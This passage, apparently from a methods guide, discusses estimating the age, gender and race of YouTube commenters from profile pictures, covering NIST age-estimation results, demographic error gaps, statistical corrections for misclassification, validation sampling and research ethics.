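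According to NIST's evaluation page, the best program in 2014 was within five years of the true age for 67% of people and had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. On the same visa photographs, the best program in the 2024 edition had an error of 3.1 years, and one that the company Regula submitted in July 2025 had an error of 2.6. But nine of the 33 programs did worse than the best program from 2014, and even the best ones were more accurate than it on only about two-thirds of the pictures.

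NIST has kept the test open, and results have continued to improve in 2026. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that a new program from Dermalog had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate in May 2026, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1 percentage point. The lowest rate for 17-year-olds had been 4.7% in the first edition and 1.9% in August 2025. If the 2026 figure uses the same measure, most of the improvement came by August 2025, and the drop from 1.9% to 1.7% could be due to chance.

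There is still no single best program. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the ages, groups, image resolution and age limit that matter to the user.

### Differences by sex and region of birth

In its first results, NIST reported that errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and this is still largely true. On the application photographs of people aged 18 to 30, 28 of the 33 programs had a larger average error for women, and NIST has not established why.

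Hanaoka and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. They grouped 34 countries into six regions and left out countries with high immigration from other continents, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds in three of the regions whom each program put at 25 or over, an error of more than seven years.

| Program | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
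|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 2025 | 7% | 1% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, June 2025 | 17% | 1% | 2% | 2% | under 1% | 0% |
| Yoti, 2025 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Dermalog, 2025 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology, 2023 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

The pattern of errors differs so much between programs that a researcher cannot correct for it with a general rule such as "add two years for women". Innovatrics' program greatly overestimated age most often for East African girls, while Dermalog's did so most often for girls from East Asia and Eastern Europe. Neurotechnology's program put three-quarters of East African boys at 25 or over. In the company's 2024 version, that share fell to 12%, but the share for East Asian boys remained at 37%.

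These gaps would distort a comparison of audiences. If the commenters on two channels were equally young, but mostly East African on the first and mostly Eastern European on the second, Innovatrics' program would report an older audience for the first. Biometric Update reports that the newest programs are narrowing the gaps. Its article *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* says that in February 2026 a program from the American company ROC reached an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission.

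None of this helps much with the 2017 YouTube study, because NIST's regional comparison includes none of the study's three countries and nobody younger than 14.

### Results below 18

Only the visa photographs include children under 14. There are 1.7 million photographs of people under 18, including 1.2 million of children under 13, so sampling error is negligible. But all the pictures come from visa applications in one country, Mexico, and NIST does not break down the children's results by sex.

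Hanaoka and colleagues found that estimates were generally more accurate for children than for adults. The best program in the first edition had an average error of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Faces change quickly in the first years of life, which gives the software more signs of age to use. For most of the better programs, the error then grows through childhood, fastest around puberty, when two children of the same age can look years apart.

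These are mean absolute errors in years at selected ages:

| Program | Age 5 | Age 8 | Age 10 | Age 12 | Age 14 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 2025 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Yoti, 2025 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Neurotechnology, 2024 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| ROC, 2024 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Brno University of Technology, 2024 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 11.7 |

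At age 12, the 33 programs had errors of 1.5 to 6.8 years, and half had an error of 2.8 years or more. For children, the choice of program therefore matters more than the general progress since 2014. Developers can also improve their programs quickly when they concentrate on these ages. Yoti's average error for ages 13 to 16 fell from 2.5 years in the version it submitted in 2023 to about 1.9 in the 2025 version.

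Accuracy on adults is a poor guide to accuracy on children. ROC's 2024 program was among the best for people aged 31 to 50, with an average error of about 3 years on application photographs. For 12-year-olds, its average error was 4.2 years, and it put only 0.5% of them within a year of their true age. If its errors had followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, about 15% of the estimates would have been that close. Nearly all the estimates must therefore have been wrong by several years in the same direction.

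The program probably overestimated the ages of 12-year-olds. Its estimates for all ages were 4 years too high on average, and its error for babies was 7.8 years, which can only be an overestimate. If so, it put almost every 12-year-old at 13 or over, and a study using it to count children under 13 would have missed nearly all the 12-year-olds. The same check shows no sign of bias in Regula's program. With an average error of 1.5 years, unbiased estimates should be within a year for about 42% of 12-year-olds, and the actual share was 44%.

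### Which side of 13?

A short calculation shows what an average error means at an age limit. Assume that the software's errors are unbiased, so that overestimates and underestimates balance at every age, and that they follow a normal distribution with the same spread at every age. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is then about 1.25 times the mean absolute error:

standard deviation = mean absolute error × √(π ÷ 2)

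If errors are normally distributed around the true age, a mean absolute error of 2 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. A child aged 10.5 would then be placed at 13 or over about 16% of the time, because the estimate would have to be at least one standard deviation too high. For a child aged 12.5, an overestimate of half a year is enough, and this happens about 42% of the time.

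The table repeats the calculation for other ages. The second column of results uses an error of 5.5 years, which Yang and colleagues reported for adults on X.

| True age | Wrong side of 13, average error 2 years | Wrong side of 13, average error 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 4% | 26% |
| 10.5 | 16% | 36% |
| 12.5 | 42% | 47% |
| 13.5 | 42% | 47% |
| 15.5 | 16% | 36% |
| 20.5 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 30.5 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

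Close to the age limit, even good software is not much better than chance. With Regula's own error for 12-year-olds, it would still put 39% of children aged 12.5 on the wrong side. Better software confines its mistakes to people near the limit. Software with an average error of 2 years classes hardly any 20-year-olds as children. Software with an average error of 5.5 years does so for one in seven, and many channels have far more 20-year-olds than 10-year-olds among their commenters. Given 100 commenters aged 10.5 and 900 aged 20.5, the less accurate software would identify 64 of the children but also count 124 adults as children.

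The assumptions favour the software. Real errors are often biased in one direction, as ROC's were, and they include more very large mistakes than a normal distribution would. The calculation also assumes that each picture is recent and shows the commenter.

Nine of NIST's 33 programs return ages in whole years, and rounding can increase the number of younger children they place at 13 or over. If a program rounds to the nearest year, an estimate of 12.6 becomes 13, and the share of children aged 10.5 whom it places at 13 or over rises from 16% to 21%. A program that always rounds down does not have this problem. Researchers should find out how their program rounds before they choose a cut-off.

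### The pull towards the average, and old pictures

Age estimates tend to lean towards the average age of the people in the training data. Suppose a blurred face could belong to an 11-year-old or to a young-looking 16-year-old, and the training data contained four times as many such 16-year-olds. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average:

(1 × 11 + 4 × 16) ÷ 5 = 15

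Developers train the network to keep its errors small across all the training pictures, so when a picture leaves the age unclear, its estimate shifts towards the ages most common in training. If most of the training pictures show adults, the network overestimates children's ages and underestimates old people's. The average error over all ages can therefore be close to zero while the estimates for children are consistently too high.

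A simple model makes the size of the effect clearer. Let m be the average age in the training data and w the weight, between 0 and 1, that the software gives to the evidence in the face. Then, on average:

estimated age = m + w × (true age − m)

If m is 30 and w is 0.9, the software estimates a 10-year-old's age as 12 and a 50-year-old's as 48. If a worse picture lowers w to 0.8, the estimate for the 10-year-old rises to 14. Actual networks are more complicated, but the model explains why a small, blurred profile picture can bias the estimate as well as add random error. The picture provides less evidence of age, so the software relies more on the average.

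If the estimates for children in the threshold example are 2 years too high and the spread stays at 2.5 years, the share of children aged 10.5 placed at 13 or over rises from 16% to 42%. For those aged 12.5, it rises from 42% to 73%.

Software tends to overestimate children's ages, but not always. The commercial services in Jung and colleagues' test overestimated them, while the general AI models in Sajib and colleagues' test guessed too young on FG-NET. Developers can also reduce the overestimation by training on more pictures of children. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the software they will use guesses too high or too low on children's pictures.

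Old pictures have the opposite effect. A girl aged 14.5 who uses a photograph from three years ago looks about 11 in it. If the software's age estimates are unbiased, with an average error of 2 years, the chance that it counts her as under 13 rises from 27% to 73%, even though it may estimate the age of the face in the picture well. A photograph that old would not change how most 40-year-olds are classified. On a channel popular with teenagers, old pictures can therefore cause many viewers to be wrongly counted as under 13.

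Profile pictures also complicate age estimates because, unlike comments, they carry no dates. If a researcher collects several years of comments and downloads the current pictures, a girl who commented at 11 may appear as she looks at 14. This makes the commenters seem older than they were when they wrote.

These errors cannot be relied on to cancel out, because the pull towards the average depends on the software and the quality of the picture, while the effect of old pictures depends on how often people replace them. Raters who judge only the face can reveal the first error but not the second. Detecting both requires knowing some commenters' actual ages when they commented.

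### From official photographs to profile pictures

NIST's pictures are much easier to analyse than most profile pictures. In a visa or application photograph, one person faces the camera, usually in good light, and an official knows when the picture was taken and how old the person was. The border photographs are the closest of the four sets to ordinary snapshots, because officers take them quickly with cheap webcams, often against a bright background, and travellers may have their heads turned.

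The percentages below are for people aged 14 to 17 whom the software put at 25 or over:

| Program | Boys, application | Boys, border | Girls, application | Girls, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2025 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Regula, 2025 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Yoti, 2025 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| Jumio, 2024 | 2.1% | 22.9% | 8.8% | 42.9% |
| Unissey, 2023 | 10.7% | 8.0% | 12.7% | 10.6% |

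Yoti's program was one of the best on children's visa photographs, but it estimated that almost a fifth of the girls in the poorer-quality border photographs were 25 or over. Idemia's program was almost as accurate on the border photographs as on the visa photographs. For profile pictures, a program that stays accurate on poor images may be a better choice than one that is more accurate only on good images.

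Different people appear in the two sets, which could explain part of the change. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also compared application and border photographs of the same people, aged 14 to 36, with each person's photographs taken within two years of each other. Most programs still did worse on the border photographs.

Lighting, contrast and the angle of the head change along with resolution, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of low resolution. The pupils are 69 pixels apart on average in the visa photographs and 38 in the border ones. If a profile picture is 100 pixels wide and the face fills half of it, they are about 22 pixels apart. Fine lines and skin texture disappear at that size, and enlarging the picture does not bring them back. NIST now reports errors by the distance between the pupils, using mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two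 new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Researchers can use those results to rule out programs that need large pictures, but the mugshots include no children under 17.

The software gives little warning when a picture is too poor to use. Most of the 33 programs returned an age for almost every photograph, and Hanaoka and colleagues point out that neural networks will process any set of pixels, whatever it shows. Researchers have to set their own minimum face size and report how many pictures they exclude as a result.

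The effect of glasses on age estimates varies by program. In the first edition of the report, NIST (2024) compared 16,677 pairs of border photographs, each showing the same person with and without glasses. Two of the six programs overestimated the ages of both men and women more when they wore glasses, while ROC's program overestimated them more when they didn't. In a one-minute video that one of the researchers filmed of himself, talking, smiling and frowning all made the estimates less stable.

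Very similar pictures of one person can produce different age estimates. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000 in almost the same pose, and Hanaoka and colleagues tested the programs on 1,991 of these pictures. The estimate changed by an average of 1 to 3 years from one picture to the next, depending on the program. The first six programs also consistently overestimated his age by about five years, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Averaging the estimates from several pictures of a commenter would reduce the variation between pictures but would not remove a constant error like this one.

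NIST did not test make-up, disguises or the filters people apply to pictures before posting them. A filter that smooths the skin could make an adult look younger, while one that adds make-up could make a 12-year-old look older. NIST's results do not show which effect would be stronger among YouTube commenters.

### Why a live selfie is easier

Websites increasingly use face-based age estimation to check users' ages, partly because laws require age checks. The Australian government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial to test several kinds of age check, including face-based estimates, before its rule restricting social media accounts for under-16s took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, ran the trial and reported on it in 2025. It concluded that age checks can work in practice, but that no single method suits every situation and that face-based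 estimates are uncertain close to the age limit.

Success in such a trial is weak evidence that the software will work on profile pictures. A live selfie is a new picture, and the website can ask the user to move closer, find better light or take off their glasses. It can also reject a blurred image and request another, and check for signs that the user is holding up a photograph of someone else. A researcher who downloads a profile picture can do none of this. NIST's test of stored photographs also lacks this cooperation, so its figures may understate how well the same software works live.

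A website can also leave a margin for error. Under Challenge 25, a 17-year-old has to look at least 25 to pass on the estimate alone, so the software can be wrong by several years without letting a minor through. This explains how NIST's Patrick Grother could tell a conference in 2024 that age estimation is potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document, as Biometric Update reported. However, adults who look young also fail the check. With Regula's program, about 13% of people aged 18 to 71 would have to prove their age in another way. Audience researchers have only the picture and can't ask for a document as a website can.

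Researchers can still use a margin by counting only faces that look well under 13. In the earlier example, where the average error is 5.5 years, lowering the cut-off from 13 to 9 reduces the share of 20-year-olds whom the software wrongly counts as children from 14% to 5%. It also reduces the share of children aged 10.5 whom the software finds, from 64% to 41%. A low cut-off therefore makes it easier to show that some children are commenting, but makes the estimate of their total number less accurate.

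## Turning labels into audience shares

A researcher who knows how often the software mislabels people can use its labels to work out each group's true share of the audience. The arithmetic is short, but measuring the error rates well enough, on pictures like the audience's, takes much more work.

### Why counting labels misleads

A group's label goes to members whom the software recognises and to non-members whom it mislabels. If p is the group's true share of the faces, then:

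labelled share = sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, this gives:

| True share | Labelled share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

The mistakes cancel out only when a group's true share is 20%, because the estimates are too high for smaller groups and too low for larger ones. These figures are "stable-in-aggregate", in An and Weber's phrase, only in the sense that a second sample would give about the same incorrect estimates.

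*Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni, Weber and colleagues, 2018) simulated networks in which a minority made up 20% of users and the software mislabelled 20% of each group. Counting the labels gave the minority a share of around 30%. Tripling the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 people hardly changed the error.

### Solving for the true share

Collecting the terms that contain p turns the equation into:

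labelled share = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × p

Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen (1978) published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. Medical papers usually write the formula in terms of specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.

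If the software labels 8% of faces as members of a group, with the error rates above, the true share is (8 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 4%. Among 1,000 faces, 40 belong to members, and the software finds 32 of them. It also wrongly labels 48 of the other 960 as members, so six in ten of the people it labels as members are not.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels. Researchers still can't tell which 32 of the 80 people are members, so if they read the comments of those labelled "children", most will be by people who aren't children.

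The formula can also give impossible answers. If the software assigns the label to only 4% of the faces, the corrected share is −1.3%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often. An impossible answer can be due to chance when the group is small, or it can mean that the error rates don't fit the pictures.

### More than two groups

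With several groups, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. Suppose checks on a channel's pictures give these invented figures:

| True group | Labelled child | Labelled teenager | Labelled adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Teenagers | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Adults | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The software labels 11% of the channel's faces as children, 28% as teenagers and 61% as adults. Each column of the matrix then gives one equation:

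11 = 0.8 × children + 0.2 × teenagers

28 = 0.2 × children + 0.6 × teenagers + 0.1 × adults

61 = 0.2 × teenagers + 0.9 × adults

The solution is 5% children, 35% teenagers and 60% adults. The share labeled as children was more than twice as high because the software mistook one in five teenagers for children. Berry and colleagues solve the same equations by inverting the matrix, which a computer can do for any number of groups.

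Merging teenagers and adults into "13 or over" makes the two-group formula usable, but the merged group's false positive rate then depends on the audience as well as on the software. On this channel the rate is 7.4%. On a second channel, with 5% children, 15% teenagers and 80% adults, it is 3.2%, because there are fewer teenagers to mislabel. The same software labels 7% of the second channel's faces as children, and correcting that figure with the first channel's rate would give a share of −0.5%. Narrower age bands reduce the problem but need more checked pictures.

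### When errors differ between audiences

Suppose two audiences are each half women, and the software always labels men correctly. It correctly labels 95% of the women in the first audience but only 80% in the second, perhaps because more of them have darker skin. It would then report 47.5% women in the first audience and 40% in the second. With 10,000 faces from each audience, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference would be highly significant in a standard test.

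An accuracy gap can also hide a real difference between audiences. If women made up just over 59% of the second audience, the software would report 47.5% women for both.

Dividing each audience's measured share by its own sensitivity gives the correct 50% for both (47.5 ÷ 0.95 and 40 ÷ 0.80). Dividing both shares by the average sensitivity of 87.5% instead gives 54.3% and 45.7%, which widens the false gap from 7.5 points to 8.6.

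Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake in comparisons of two AI models graded by a third. On biology questions, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity minus the false positive rate separately for each group, and reporting the difference between groups with a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing the rates is safe, because a small validation sample can miss a large gap.

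### Drawing the validation sample

The researcher should draw the sample from the faces the study counts after all exclusions, with a separate sample for each audience being compared. A simple random sample works, but it includes few members of a rare group. In the 4% example, only about 16 of 400 random faces would be members, too few to measure sensitivity.

It is more efficient to draw separately from the faces with the label and those without it. Suppose the software labels 800 of 10,000 faces as members. The researcher checks 200 of the 800, so that each stands for 4 faces, and 460 of the other 9,200, so that each stands for 20. If the checkers find 80 members in the first batch and 4 in the second, the estimated total is:

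(80 × 4) + (4 × 20) = 400 members, or 4% of the faces

The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 660 faces drawn entirely at random. The estimate depends heavily on the four members in the second batch, since one more or one fewer would change it by 0.2 points.

A researcher who pooled the checked faces without the weights of 4 and 20 would calculate a sensitivity of 95%, when the true figure is 80%, and a false positive rate of 21%, when the true figure is 5%.

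Checkers make mistakes too, and having an expert review every picture is expensive. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose having two people label the whole validation sample and an expert label a random part of it. The expert can focus on pictures where the two disagree but must also review some where they agree, because both may be wrong. In their experiments, using all three sets of labels reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

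The accuracy of the result still depends on the expert's evidence. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label the expert would give. That definition suits perceived race, but an expert can't tell from a profile picture whether a child is 12 or 13. For age, the researcher needs evidence from outside the picture, such as a dated birthday post.

### How large the sample must be

Error rates from a validation sample are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries through to the corrected share. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula. Let L be the labelled share, n the number of faces the software labelled, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate, and a and b the numbers of members and non-members in the validation sample. Then:

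variance = [L(1 − L) ÷ n + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ a + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ b] ÷ (s − f)²

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the 4% example with 10,000 faces, it is:

| What the researcher knows about the error rates | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Exact values | ±0.7 points |
| Estimates from 100 members and 1,000 non-members | ±1.9 points |
| Estimates from 100 members and 100 non-members | ±5.5 points |

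With 100 of each, the study could not show that the group was present at all. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because that rate applies to the 96% of people who are not members. Researchers counting a rare group should therefore check many faces of people outside the group.

In an HIV survey described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 women without HIV.

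The last part of the formula, division by (s − f)², increases the variance more when the software is less accurate. If the software labels 90% of each group correctly, the variance is multiplied by 1.56. At 80% the factor is 2.78, and at 60% it is 25. Berry and colleagues found that the correction gave reasonable estimates when sensitivity was above 80%, but that the variance grew quickly below that. Sensitivity is well below 80% for several of the race categories described earlier.

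For small shares, a symmetrical margin of error can extend below zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. One alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws both the main sample and the validation sample thousands of times and records how much the corrected share varies.

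### Why published error rates are not enough

Using a published error rate avoids this checking, but small differences in the rate have large effects on the estimated share. When the software labels 8% of faces as members of a group and its sensitivity is 80%, the true share is 7.7% with a false positive rate of 2%, but 1.4% with a rate of 7%. Differences in picture quality, software version or audience age could easily change the rate by that much.

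Yang and colleagues' published test on social media profiles has the same limitation. Their full confusion matrices for X users are in the right form for the correction but leave out ambiguous users. According to Berry and colleagues, the members of each group in the checked sample must resemble the members of that group in the whole study. The checked sample may contain too many women, for instance, as long as their pictures are typical of the women in the audience.

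*Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* quotes the average confidence of Face++ when discussing the software's accuracy. That figure can't be used to correct an audience share either, because it doesn't show which groups the software confuses with each other.

If a researcher cannot obtain a validation sample, they can at least calculate the corrected share for a range of plausible error rates and report the full range of results. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving out combinations of error rates that produce a share below 0% or above 100%.

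### Combining checked pictures with machine labels

Newer methods don't need a sensitivity or a false positive rate. One of them, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), measures the software's average error on a random sample of checked faces and subtracts that error from the result for all the faces.

Suppose the software labels 8% of all faces as members of a group. In a checked sample of 1,000 faces, it labels 9% as members, while the checkers find 4.6%. The software's figure for the sample is 4.4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole audience is 8 − 4.4, or 3.6%. The same method can correct an average age. If the average estimated age is 24, and the estimates in the checked sample are 1.5 years too high on average, the corrected average is 22.5.

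Subtracting the full error is not always best, because an inaccurate program adds noise of its own. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the software:

estimate = checked share + λ × (labelled share of all faces − labelled share of checked faces)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the software's results. The best value for this example is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 4.6 + 0.4 × (8 − 9), or 4.2%.

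Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods mathematically. Their formulas imply the following numbers of randomly chosen faces to check for a margin of ±1 percentage point, if the software has labelled a very large number of faces:

| Method | Group with a 4% share (sensitivity 80%, false positive rate 5%) | Women with a 50% share (95% of both sexes labelled correctly) |
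|---|---|---|
| Checked faces only, ignoring the software | 1,480 | 9,600 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3,550 | 2,250 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,090 | 1,920 |
| PPI++ | 1,040 | 1,820 |

The machine labels save most of the checking for gender. For the rare group, the best of the three corrections saves only 29%, and the other two are worse than ignoring the software. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) explains the difference with a rule of thumb that the saving from PPI++ is roughly the square of the correlation between the machine labels and the truth. The squared correlation is 0.81 for women and 0.29 for the rare group.

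These figures suggest that the 2017 YouTube study could have checked its labels for all the Brazilian channels together with a random sample of 1,000 or 2,000 of the 129,286 Brazilian faces. Each English-language channel had so few faces that people could have labelled all of them.

PPI++ is risky with very small checked samples because the researcher also has to estimate λ from them. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that estimating λ from 40 or fewer checked items made the results look more precise than they were, and set λ to 1 instead.

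#### Design-based supervised learning

Audience researchers often want to relate labels to other variables, for example to test whether women comment more on some topics than on others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows that uncorrected labels can badly distort such an analysis. In a simulation with 90% accurate labels, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

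Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives every picture a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (true label − prediction) ÷ probability of checking

The second part applies only to pictures that someone checked. In the earlier example, 40% of faces with the group's label belong to members, and the researcher checks one in four. Such a face has a value of 0.4 if nobody checks it, 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8 if a checker confirms the label, and 0.4 − 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = −1.2 if a checker rejects it. Values of 2.8 and −1.2 make no sense for one person, but the values average 0.4 across all such faces, and the researcher can use them in place of the labels in a regression.

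The guarantee holds however bad the software is, as long as the researcher sets the probability of checking each picture in advance and no picture's probability is zero. Checking only the doubtful cases breaks this rule because the other pictures have no chance of being checked.

Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the method to pictures in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*. They studied what makes protest images look violent, which images people shared on Twitter in the Black Lives Matter movement, and how American news outlets pictured migrant caravans. They found that even small errors by highly accurate systems can substantially bias the results.

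The method is not always the most precise choice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that its performance depended on the dataset. On one dataset, it did worse than prediction-powered inference at every sample size, and worse than using the experts' labels alone. The researchers could not identify the cause.

Some methods are meant to work without checked pictures. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which uses several AI models to label administrative text, describes one that infers the error rates of three or more programs from how they disagree. The method assumes that the programs' mistakes are independent, given the true label and the item's known features. Face programs are unlikely to meet that condition, since a blurred picture can cause errors in all of them at once.

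### What correction leaves out

All these methods correct the labels on the faces in the sample. They can't account for commenters without a usable face or viewers who never commented. At the 2017 study's coverage of Brazilian commenters, correcting a group's share of the faces from 8% to 4% would change the possible range for its share of all commenters from 0.3–96.0% to 0.2–95.8%.

Correction formulas also don't make up for an unrepresentative validation sample. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested this with human samples skewed by age, gender, race and other traits. Adding AI predictions through prediction-powered inference gave larger errors than using the skewed human data alone, whatever the size of the human sample. The skew may have caused little error in those experiments to begin with, so this is only modest evidence about audiences. But if the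 checkers see only clear portraits, no formula can show how accurately the software classifies blurred ones.

Weighting can help with missing people when the researcher knows something relevant about them. In the HIV survey, 19 women refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled them in age, education, drinking and sex work, which raised the estimate from 2.4% to 2.5%. A YouTube researcher has little more than a display name and comments for someone whose profile picture doesn't show a face.

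*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) used official population figures to estimate how Twitter users differed from the European population by age and gender, and adjusted for the difference. In many regions, its population estimates were within 10% of the true figures. But there is no census of a YouTube channel's viewers, and national figures can't replace one, because the audience of a children's channel, for example, should not match the national population.

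### What a paper should report

- The number of people remaining at each step, from commenters to labelled faces, and which of these groups the percentages describe.
- The software's name and version, the date of use, the categories it offered and any cut-offs for age, confidence or picture size.
- How the researchers drew the validation sample, including each picture's probability of selection.
- Who checked the pictures, what evidence they had and how often they disagreed.
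- The confusion matrix in counts, separately for each audience in a comparison.
- The labelled share beside the corrected share, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

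## Consent, research ethics and law for pictures posted in public

Anyone who reads the comments under a video can see the commenters' profile pictures, but whether a researcher may download them and estimate each person's age, gender and race depends on ethics boards, YouTube and the law, which apply different tests. In the European Union, it also depends on the attribute, because the law treats race much more strictly than age or gender.

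### Whether posting a picture is consent

Consent means that people know what someone proposes to do and can refuse. Commenters usually don't know that an audience study is happening, and by the time they could read about it, the software has already labelled their faces. Posting a picture is therefore not consent to face analysis, and researchers who defend the method have to argue that they don't need consent.

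Researchers have a reasonable case for analysing these pictures without consent. The pictures are public, and a paper reporting that 60% of a channel's commenters are women reveals nothing about any one of them. Asking for consent would also distort the sample. Few of the three million Brazilian commenters in the 2017 study would have answered a request, and those who agreed would probably have differed from those who refused. A strict consent rule would in practice prevent the research, including research meant to protect children from illegal advertising.

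The case against using these pictures starts from the fact that people usually post them so that others in the conversation can recognise them. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, passing on information can be wrong even if it was never secret, when it breaks the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. Utrecht University's *Social media research*, a guide for its own staff, warns that users may believe a public platform is more private than it is, and may not expect academics to use their data. Someone who notices a stranger watching them in a park can also walk away, but commenters cannot avoid a researcher they never see collecting their pictures.

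Scale also matters, because a viewer sees one face beside one comment, while a program can label 100,000 faces and store the results beside the account names. This creates a new record of strangers' apparent age and race. The record can leak, and the people in it can't correct wrong labels because they don't know about it. Publishing only totals keeps individual labels out of the paper but doesn't protect the stored files.

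### What users think of research on their posts

In *“Participant” Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Fiesler and Proferes surveyed Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent, although their views depended on the context. In *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research* (2017), Williams, Burnap and colleagues argue that researchers must do more than stay within what a platform's terms legally permit. The British Twitter users they surveyed were most comfortable when researchers asked for consent and made the tweets anonymous.

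People's views of a study also depend on its purpose. Massive Science, a science news site, describes a survey in which active Facebook users in the United States accepted health research on their data but not research in computer science, psychology or gender studies. Most audience studies based on faces come from computer scientists. Respondents minded less when researchers asked for consent, and they thought it more suitable to collect public comments about food or science than personal posts in groups.

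Mikal, Hurst and Conway reported in 2016 that Twitter users were far more comfortable with researchers monitoring depression across a whole population than with researchers assessing individuals. This finding favours audience research, which reports on populations, although its software has to assess each individual first.

These surveys were mostly about written posts. They are good evidence against assuming that commenters expect researchers to use their data, but they don't show how many people would object to a program that labelled their face, added the label to a total and deleted the picture.

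### How ethics boards treat public data

In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule govern research on people when the government funds or conducts it. They apply when researchers interact with someone or handle identifiable private information. Studies of public posts usually fall outside the rule or qualify for an exemption, so researchers can analyse the posts without consent. Ethics boards differ, but some treat such a study like watching people in a public place. Liu and colleagues used similar reasoning when they did not seek approval for their YouTube study.

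This reasoning applies less well to face analysis than to reading comments. The Common Rule also covers researchers who *generate* identifiable private information, and a board could decide that a race label attached to an account is new information of that kind. Under the rule, boards should not count the long-term effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research, so a board may disregard the possibility that advertisers will use the results to target a group.

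University guidance is often stricter than the regulations. Macquarie University's *Research Using Social Media Data* warns against treating accessible content as freely available for research. One of its examples is an attempt to predict sexual orientation from dating-profile photos without consent. Audience estimation usually has a less threatening purpose, but it also uses software to infer a personal attribute from a face photo that someone posted for another reason. The University of Surrey's *Ethics Guidance for Social Media Research* (2024) notes that ordinary users often expect privacy, and that collecting posts without contacting anyone may be riskier than it seems. It accepts, however, that researchers can sometimes make a case for proceeding without consent.

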